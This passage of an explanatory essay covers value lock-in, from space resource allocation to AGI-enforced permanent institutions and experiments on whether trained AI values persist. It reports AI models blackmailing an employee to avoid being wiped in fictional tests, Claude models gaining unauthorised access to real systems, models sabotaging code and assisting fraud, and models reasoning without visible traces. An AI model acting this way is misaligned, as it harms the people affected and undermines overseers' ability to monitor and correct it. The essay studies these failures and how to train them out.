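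An auction of space resources favours whoever is richest at the time. It also favours any small group that cares about distant galaxies, because most other buyers would probably bid very little for them. An auction would concentrate ownership, but it would also spread wealth if everyone on Earth received an equal share of the proceeds.

Who benefits from a planned allocation depends on how the planners define a recipient. If every country received an equal share, each citizen of Tuvalu would get over 100,000 times as much as each citizen of India. If every person received an equal share, the planners would have to decide whether digital minds are people, and a digital mind that could copy itself might claim a new share for every copy.

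Georgia's land lotteries were a planned allocation, and by some standards a good one. They were open and very hard to corrupt, and nearly every white man in the state took part. But the planners gave nothing to the people who already lived on the land, and they misjudged areas they had barely seen. They chose 490-acre parcels for one area because part of it was swamp, and used the same size on the much better land further west. They chose 40-acre parcels for another area because they expected to find gold there, but it had little.

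### Whether a first allocation in space would hold

MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of whether star systems would be defence-dominant, but they give two reasons to expect it. Long distances make attacks resource-intensive and leave neighbours with less to fight about. A defender could also surround a system with dust. A spacecraft travelling at 99% of the speed of light would hit a milligram of dust with the energy of more than 100 tonnes of TNT.

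Dust is a good defence against attackers who arrive at full speed. It does much less to stop those who slow down first, although slowing down gives the defender more time to prepare. An attacker who controls a thousand systems might also choose to attack just one. On Earth, as Forethought acknowledges, castles and trenches each favoured the defender until somebody invented a way past them. The argument holds only if defence keeps its advantage until nothing important is left to invent, and permanently after that. As with laws and norms, even a tiny constant risk would eventually undo the allocation. If each system had a one-in-a-million chance of being captured each year, only 37% would still be in their original hands after a million years.

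I think the settlers' loyalty is a bigger problem. A message takes over four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If a distant colony abandons its founders' values, the founders will learn of it long afterwards. Defence-dominance will then protect the colony from them as well as from rivals, because it protects whoever currently controls a system, whatever their values. Forethought suggests that the first probes could build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, but the colony can ignore those instructions.

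So for the founders' values to last, the settlers must also either keep them voluntarily or be AI systems whose values cannot drift. Georgia's windfalls disappeared in the passage from father to son. Owners who never died would avoid that step, but they could still sell their property, lose it through bad judgement or change their minds about how to use it.

### The law in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, so no country may claim part of the Moon as its territory. The treaty has no explicit rule about material extracted and taken away, and several countries have filled this gap in their own favour. A United States law of 2015 allows American citizens to own and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed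 similar laws.

The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for space exploration that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, support the same interpretation. Under the accords, extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not. The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes a rival approach and calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty countries belong to it and none of the leading space powers has ratified it. As of 2026, countries have still not agreed on how much anyone may take, and a United Nations working group has until 2027 to recommend principles on space resources.

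The distinction between extracting resources and appropriating territory makes sense for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but much less for a company that takes apart an entire asteroid and owns all the pieces. Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space would violate the treaty, and describes the American position as very permissive. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice. The ban on claiming territory has lasted since 1967, but in that time nobody has been able to hold any territory worth claiming.

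### Whether to delay

Because so much is uncertain, one option is to postpone dividing space resources. Forethought suggests restricting large claims only once certain conditions are met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, except for scientific missions. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects to need permission soon.

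The main objection to negotiating early, raised by MacAskill's critic, is that negotiators who wait could write a better treaty with help from AI and would know more about what resources space contains. Similarly, Georgia's surveyors would have drawn a better grid if they had waited until someone had prospected for gold.

However, later negotiators may have less reason to be fair. When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, neither superpower could be sure which would reach the Moon first, so each had something to gain from a ban on territorial claims. If one country is far ahead by the time space becomes valuable, it may see no need to share, even if all the negotiators are well advised.

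This is a reason to agree early to postpone claims and to divide the resources later. But a postponement also has winners and losers. If it ends on a fixed date, it favours whichever country is ahead on that date. If it ends only when every country agrees, any one of them can block settlement forever and make the temporary rule permanent. And since breaking the rule could eventually give someone access to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, a promise alone is unlikely to hold. Other countries would need to be able to detect a violation early enough to stop it.

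### From resources to values

People who own resources can spread their values by paying for schools, campaigns and armies, and by bargaining with people who want something else. For example, after emancipation, former slaveholders in the American South still had enough influence to help win laws that restricted where freed people could work and gave landowners first claim on their tenants' crops.

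The owners of an empty star system might also decide what kinds of people or digital minds to create there and what to teach them. A group that receives a tenth of all star systems might eventually make up a tenth of everyone alive, even if it began as a few hundred people.

But resources can stay in place while the values of the people who control them change completely. Russia has kept most of its territory since 1900, while its rulers have been an Orthodox monarchy, a communist party that closed churches, and a government that is friendly to the Church again. The communists therefore inherited Siberia, which tsars had conquered to strengthen the monarchy.

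The number of owners also matters. If a single government receives everything, one change in its values can improve or ruin the whole future. If thousands of groups with different values receive separate star systems, no single mistake spreads everywhere, and unpopular values can survive somewhere. But nobody can stop cruelty in a system that defends itself well. A law against mistreating fish, for example, would apply only in systems whose owners accepted it. To make it apply everywhere, campaigners would have to make it a condition of settlement before the ships left, then rely on the settlers to keep their word.

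## The argument that AI could make institutions permanent

Campaigners who rely on settlers to keep a promise about fish have the same problem as the drafters of every constitution so far, because both need other people to enforce their rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could solve this problem. They describe AGI-based institutions, in which AGI systems do all the essential work, including enforcing the institution's own rules. They claim people with AGI could build an institution that competently pursues almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

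Nobody has built a permanent institution, so the argument is about how one could be designed. It starts with what ended past regimes and changed past values, and then covers how each of these causes could be prevented.

| Why regimes and values changed | Example | What AGI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers aged and died | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace lost ones |
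| Each generation learned its values imperfectly from the last | Later Norwegians reversed much of what their founders wrote | Stored minds keep the original values |
| Agents had aims of their own | Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Aligned AI systems share the institution's aims |
| People rebelled | Slaves in Saint-Domingue defeated the French | Loyal AI systems outnumber rebels and spot plots early |
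| New technology favoured new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The institution limits new technology, or nothing important is left to invent |
| Outsiders invaded or set a tempting example | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One institution governs everyone, so there are no outsiders |

It is unclear how much each cause matters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because a ruler who never ages can still fall to a coup, so ageing probably matters most in regimes that have already learned to prevent coups.

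Removing one cause of change achieves little while the others remain. If each of the six causes gives a regime a 1% chance of ending each year, the regime lasts about 17 years on average, and abolishing death raises this only to 20. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime must face a combined risk from all causes of at most about one in 1.4 million a year, so a design that handles five causes perfectly and the sixth badly will fail.

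### How the design works

The founders begin by storing their values in a form that can answer new questions. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after their deaths. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as a whole-brain emulation, which is a human brain copied into software, or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the founders.

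Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose an institution keeps 41 copies of a mind made up of a quadrillion bits. Each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year, independently of the others, and the institution compares and repairs the copies annually. A bit changes permanently only if at least 21 copies of it flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

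$$\binom{41}{21} \times 0.01^{21} \times 0.99^{20} \approx 2 \times 10^{-31}$$

The chance that even one of the quadrillion bits changes within a million years is then about one in 4.5 billion. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies around the world.

The founders then give the institution's work to aligned AI systems, which competently pursue its goals and cause harm only by mistake. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version would be enough for a permanent institution. The systems wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people. A dominant institution could ban cheaper and less reliable AI, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The systems' values would also only have to be close to the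 founders'. For example, a system that enforces a weapons ban could settle some borderline cases differently from its makers, as long as it stopped all the serious violations.

Even an aligned system has to keep learning to do its job, and learning might change what it values. The institution can limit this by frequently resetting systems to a state it has already tested. When a decision is important or unfamiliar, it can start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, let them discuss the case, and take a majority vote. Some work, such as research, requires long experience, which a reset would erase. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject could instead supervise the system doing the research and approve each new design.

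Finally, the institution has to protect itself from disasters and enemies. It can store enough energy to survive a few years without sunlight, which would let it outlast the effects of most large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. To guard against enemies, it could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times what the world economy then produced.

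But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and AGI might make the world far richer. The institution might also need much less surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control.

### What the argument assumes

*AGI and Lock-in* makes a claim about what is feasible and says little about what is likely. Its conclusion depends on three conditions:

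- Somebody solves the alignment problem well enough. If nobody does, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, which would not bring ordinary politics back.
- One institution has uncontested military and economic power, or a large majority of the world's powers agree to create such an institution.
- The people in charge want it to last, and go on wanting this until they have built it.

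They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every way that values might change. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and perhaps dealing with aliens, who might be stronger.

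Even if all of this is feasible, the far future may not depend much on who builds the institution. Perhaps almost nobody would create one they couldn't later change, or most people would reach similar conclusions after enough thought.

### Other ways to make values permanent

MacAskill adds several mechanisms in Forethought's essay on path dependence, some of which don't require anyone to try to build a permanent state. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Biological life extension would have a weaker effect, because a person who lives for a thousand years can still change their mind.

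People will also be able to design their successors. They will probably choose what most future AI systems want, and perhaps what their own children want. A dictator who could do this wouldn't need much surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Ordinary parents and companies might also make current values persist, without intending to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may partly work this way too. If each generation designs the next to share its moral views, this source of progress disappears.

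People may even be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain, and social pressure might push moderate people to make themselves unable to hold views their community finds disgusting. Some of these changes would leave a person with no motive to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep wanting this. Such changes would affect the far future mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time and competitors with more flexible minds didn't displace them.

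Other mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. At technological maturity, when people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new technology will upset the existing order. If power is concentrated in one country or person, there may be no rivals left to force a change. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, many separate powers could each keep what they have.

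Countries could also bind themselves with treaties that AI enforces. Each would build its military and police systems to obey the treaty, and would inspect the others' systems to confirm that they do. These inspections would require reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings far more reliably than anyone can today. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that some early private deals would also depend on AI for arbitration and enforcement, because common law typically doesn't enforce contracts over future income.

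An institution may not need to dominate the world to become permanent, because rivals could create a lasting one by treaty. Two rivals who would never accept a common government might still accept a narrow agreement that neither can break, such as one not to attack each other's satellites. A mistake in the agreement would then be very hard to correct unless they had agreed in advance on a way to amend it.

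### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this account, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

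Whether this works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one period to the next. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each period, they need to get through 17 periods to rule for 1.3 million years, and their chance of doing so is

$$0.9^{17} \approx 17\%$$

That is much better than a regime with a 10% chance of falling every decade, which would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. But the chance of survival keeps shrinking, and reaches about 6% after 1.3 billion years. For the regime to have a good chance of lasting forever, each period must also be safer than the one before. If the risk of failure is 10% in the first period and halves each time, the chance of never failing is about 81%.

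Many past rulers have used their power to gain more, but none has kept doing so for long. MacAskill's argument requires AI to change this by giving rulers better tools in each period than they had in the last. It also requires rulers to keep the same goals. Leaders who secure 40 years of power may spend those years reconsidering what the power is for, or fighting one another over it.

The same process could start with good intentions. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a group that first makes society stable in general, then becomes more confident about its values over hundreds of years of reflection. There might be no single moment when anyone decides to make those values permanent.

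### Whether a stored mind keeps its meaning

Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs a mind correctly, but not that the mind will apply its old values to a new situation as the founders would have wanted. MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But Madison and Hamilton soon disagreed about what it allowed. In 1791 Madison told Congress that the Constitution didn't permit a national bank, while Hamilton persuaded George Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating a second one. A court that wanted Madison's interpretation would have to decide whether to consult him as he was in 1791 or as he was in 1816.

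A law on farmed fish would raise similar problems. Suppose the founders store a mind that understands exactly what they meant by cruelty to fish, and 500 years later a company breeds fish that feel no pain, or grows fish muscle in tanks. The stored mind would need to learn a lot before judging either case, and its answer might depend on who explains the facts and in what order.

Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem, which is why they would brief many copies in different ways and let them vote. Voting works well against random errors. If each of 41 copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about once in 27 billion cases. But the copies start out identical, so some errors will affect all of them. If half of each copy's risk comes from something that misleads every copy at once, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, however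 many copies vote.

Such errors threaten the founders' intentions more than the institution's survival. An institution that misreads its founders could still last for a million years if it always reaches a clear decision and has the power to enforce it, and the result might be a permanent order that nobody ever wanted.

### Whether the institution would have to stop thinking

An AI system that encounters a good new moral argument may change its values for the same reason a thoughtful person would. The institution then has to decide whether the system has learned something or been corrupted. One test in *AGI and Lock-in* is to give a less-informed copy of the system an accurate summary of what the better-informed copy now wants, and ask whether the better-informed copy has broken a rule that the less-informed copy never wanted broken.

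This test flags moral progress as well as corruption. Suppose slaveholders had stored a mind in 1750 and later exposed one copy of it to everything the abolitionists wrote. If that copy came to oppose slavery, the original would probably report that the copy had gone badly wrong. An institution that trusts the original will keep the original's values, including the mistaken ones.

A very cautious institution could go further and avoid the arguments. It could use simple AI systems to recognise a troublesome line of reasoning and stop it from spreading, or it could ban philosophical research for everyone. Values that would prove incoherent on reflection could then last, because nobody would reflect on them. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose this.

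An institution may not always need to ban inquiry to make its values permanent. Some AI systems might keep their values separate from everything else they learn, so that no argument could change them. Other institutions might have values that survive any amount of scrutiny. But if all institutions that think hard about ethics eventually reach the same conclusions, only those that refuse to do so could make different values permanent. Bad values would then usually last only if somebody suppressed inquiry, which is easier to notice than a slow change in what people believe.

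### Whether rigidity would make it fragile

Schwitzgebel doubts that an unchangeable system of world government could last a billion years, because it might not cope with unforeseen problems. History offers some support for this, since rigid constitutions tend to have shorter lives. But an AI system that controlled the army could stop rulers from replacing a constitution they couldn't amend, so the historical pattern may not apply.

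An institution could also be rigid about its goals but flexible about how it pursues them. A government with the permanent goal of protecting fish could still learn new ways to prevent disease in fish farms. An institution that stops technological or philosophical progress to avoid drift is in greater danger, because it might need the knowledge that progress would have produced.

Natural disasters alone would probably not destroy a stagnant institution quickly. *AGI and Lock-in* uses Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance each century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, since it wouldn't need crops or catch diseases. The greater danger may come from its own computers, because millions of copies of the same software would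 all have the same security flaws. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could forever bind future people who are creative and intelligent in the ways philosophers value. A ruler might avoid this problem by designing people who never want to question the rules, but that would remove the qualities that made their future seem worth protecting.

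### Whether people would choose it

Many people would have reasons to want some permanence. Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. Idealists may think it reckless to leave open the possibility that fascists will one day take over. Even people who only want to be safe in their own lifetimes may choose more stability than they otherwise would, because with AGI, many wars and political upheavals could happen within a few years.

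Finnveden and colleagues think that coordinating with others is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Many people also object to giving AI this kind of authority at all, and the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about it in public in November 2026.

The dispute began with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, in which Mills (2026) wrote that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI clearly makes safer decisions than people do, insisting on human control causes avoidable deaths. The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases."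 He has also said that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will and saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

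Other executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

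On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

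None of these executives publicly supported permanent government by AI. This is some evidence that few people would openly choose it, although the executives all have commercial and political reasons to say they favour human control.

But people could build most of what such a government needs without deciding to create one. Policing and soldiering are tasks, and a country might automate them one at a time because machines do them more safely. Once it had finished, there would be no human soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes have. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for cancer drugs but much less clear for armies. OpenAI's limits wouldn't necessarily prevent this either, because permanent institutions may need only AI of about human intelligence.

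Some people may go along with handing control to AI because they see no alternative. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take charge a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

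### Using the same tools to keep values open

The methods that could make a dictator's values permanent could also protect elections. AI systems might guard polling stations, count votes, refuse to arrest opposition leaders, and disarm anyone attempting a coup, while taking no position on what voters should decide. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let its people change the system by voting.

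This would be lock-in by the broad definition, because it would greatly reduce the uncertainty about whether elections will continue. Voters could still decide what to vote for, including whether to protect fish, so they could correct the kind of unseen error that MacAskill, in a 2026 interview with Wiblin, warns against locking in.

A society that leaves everything open to change, including elections, risks losing that openness permanently. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of voting to abolish elections, and the new rulers have the technology to make that decision permanent. Elections then have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. So keeping values open for a very long time may require some protection that a majority can't remove.

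That protection would also involve value judgements, because the enforcing systems would need definitions of a fair election and of a voter. If digital minds can vote, one of them might win an election by making a billion copies of itself, but excluding them might leave billions of beings with no say in how others treat them. Existing voters could extend the franchise, as they often have before. But slaves in Saint-Domingue won their freedom by breaking the law, which a perfectly enforced constitution would have prevented.

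An AI system that can detect every coup can probably also detect every dissident, and only its goals determine which of them it acts against. Anyone who could secretly change those goals would already have the tools for a permanent dictatorship.

Founders could limit these risks by making the enforcement temporary. MacAskill notes that treaties enforced by AI needn't last indefinitely, and the same is true of constitutions. For instance, the systems that protect elections could shut down after 30 years unless voters renewed them. Voters could then correct a bad definition of a fair election, or admit a group the founders had left out. But if voters failed to agree on a renewal, whoever was strongest when the systems shut down might write the next constitution alone.

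## Experiments on whether values given to AI systems last

To guard an election or a fishing law, AI systems must keep the values they are given. Researchers can already partly test whether language models keep their values. A company first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further to behave as the company wants. The effects of this further training might not last, either because they don't carry over to new situations or because later training gradually undoes them.

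### Which lessons carry over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when tested in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads in office emails that Kyle, an employee, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

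| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging result for teaching a model lasting values. In those training examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they differ greatly from the tests. They still worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

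Training a model on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on near-copies. Those models may differ in other ways too, but a good score on a familiar test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

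Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In a separate experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Their explanation is that a model falls back on its pretraining when later training doesn't cover a situation, and the pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its better values seem to have been tied partly to the Claude character, which it didn't always play. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

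Anthropic's own researchers don't claim that training usually carries over this well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants, found large differences between methods that look similar, and admit that they can't fully explain several of their results. So some lessons carry over, but nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

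Newer models have also misbehaved outside fictional tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside company's mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same month, Anthropic published case studies of models from several companies sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

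### Whether lessons survive further training

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the constitution's effects would last by putting four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Three of the versions had already been trained on documents about the constitution, and they kept their advantage over the fourth. Documents and reinforcement learning together produced better behaviour than either did alone.

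This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward something unrelated, such as finishing a task quickly, or something that conflicts with what the model was first taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

A study of AI agents that do alignment research has a similar gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But according to Anthropic, the researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other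 tasks.

Companies keep replacing their models, so values also have to pass from one generation to the next. Older models now help by writing training examples for newer ones. For the advice conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers and then rewrote them using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

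Sonnet 4 itself misbehaved in 22% of those tests, but a model trained on its rewritten answers did much better. This is hopeful because it means something isn't necessarily lost each time one model teaches another. However, people had chosen the teacher, written the constitution and checked the results. The experiment doesn't show what would happen over a hundred generations if nobody did these things.

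Some models have also reasoned about how training will change them, which makes it harder to know whether good behaviour during training will last.

### What this means for permanent institutions

Current models haven't shown the reliability that a permanent institution would need. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose an institution faces one decisive test of its AI systems' loyalty each year and wants an even chance of lasting a million years. Showing that its systems were reliable enough would take about four million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble situations nobody has faced yet.

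Reading a model's written reasoning may help find failures that tests miss, but finding them this way is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect what happens inside a model.

A model can be good enough for everyday use and still fall far short of this standard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

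It may still become possible to preserve an AI system's values reliably. Within about a year of describing the blackmail problem, Anthropic's researchers had nearly eliminated it on their own tests. An institution could also avoid some of the difficulty by resetting its most important systems instead of retraining them, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. But a reset system could still misjudge a situation that its training didn't cover.

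Models may even become too hard to change. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that they will become harder to steer as they grow more capable and more aware of their situation, starting with an abrupt change. The prediction would be wrong if more capable models are just as easy to steer as less capable ones. One proposed test is to measure how much retraining it takes to reverse a model's refusal to do something. If the prediction is right, a company could end up with a model whose mistaken values resist correction, even though nobody decided to make them permanent.

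### Whether models hold their users' beliefs in place

AI might also make values last by influencing people. Models learn from what people write and prefer, and people then learn from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones.

Suppose 100 people are trying to estimate how much farmed fish suffer. Each keeps gathering evidence and also consults the same AI, which forms its view from what they tell it. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer partly repeats what they said earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting an opinion as much as one's own. In this model, everyone eventually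 reaches the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \leq 1$$

and everyone settles on a confident false belief if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If the product is 1.1, each trip around the loop multiplies the influence of early opinions by 1.1, or almost 14,000-fold after 100 trips. New evidence comes in at a steady rate and can't keep up.

The result depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting, and on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI averages people's opinions, each person's weight is $1/(N-1)$, and the product is $\lambda_2$. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

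They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model. The agents began with opinions taken from an online debating forum, then repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what language models do when told to defer. Real users may behave differently.

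Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each time, although the results on other measures were less clear for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two falls were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

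Even if the new versions caused the drops, this wouldn't show that anyone's values had become fixed. The study measured what people typed, and people can ask about fewer moral questions without changing their minds about any of them. A year is also too short to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

Experiments on people more often show AI changing beliefs than preserving them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. It also cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy.

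### Assistants that remember who their users were

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned about personal assistants that learn a user's values and then reflect them back. Such an assistant might hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Their basic model for one person is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M)$$

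Here $V$ is the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ is the values that would best suit current conditions. The assistant pulls $V$ towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$ and updates $M$ at speed $\lambda$. The user learns from experience at speed $w$.

If conditions change steadily, the user ends up trailing them by $(\alpha+\lambda)/(\lambda w)$ time steps. The values in the table are calculated from the equations with $w = 0.05$, the paper's default. The last column shows how much of the gap remains 120 steps after a sudden change.

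| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Assistant's learning speed ($\lambda$) | Steps behind a steady change | Gap left after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 5% |

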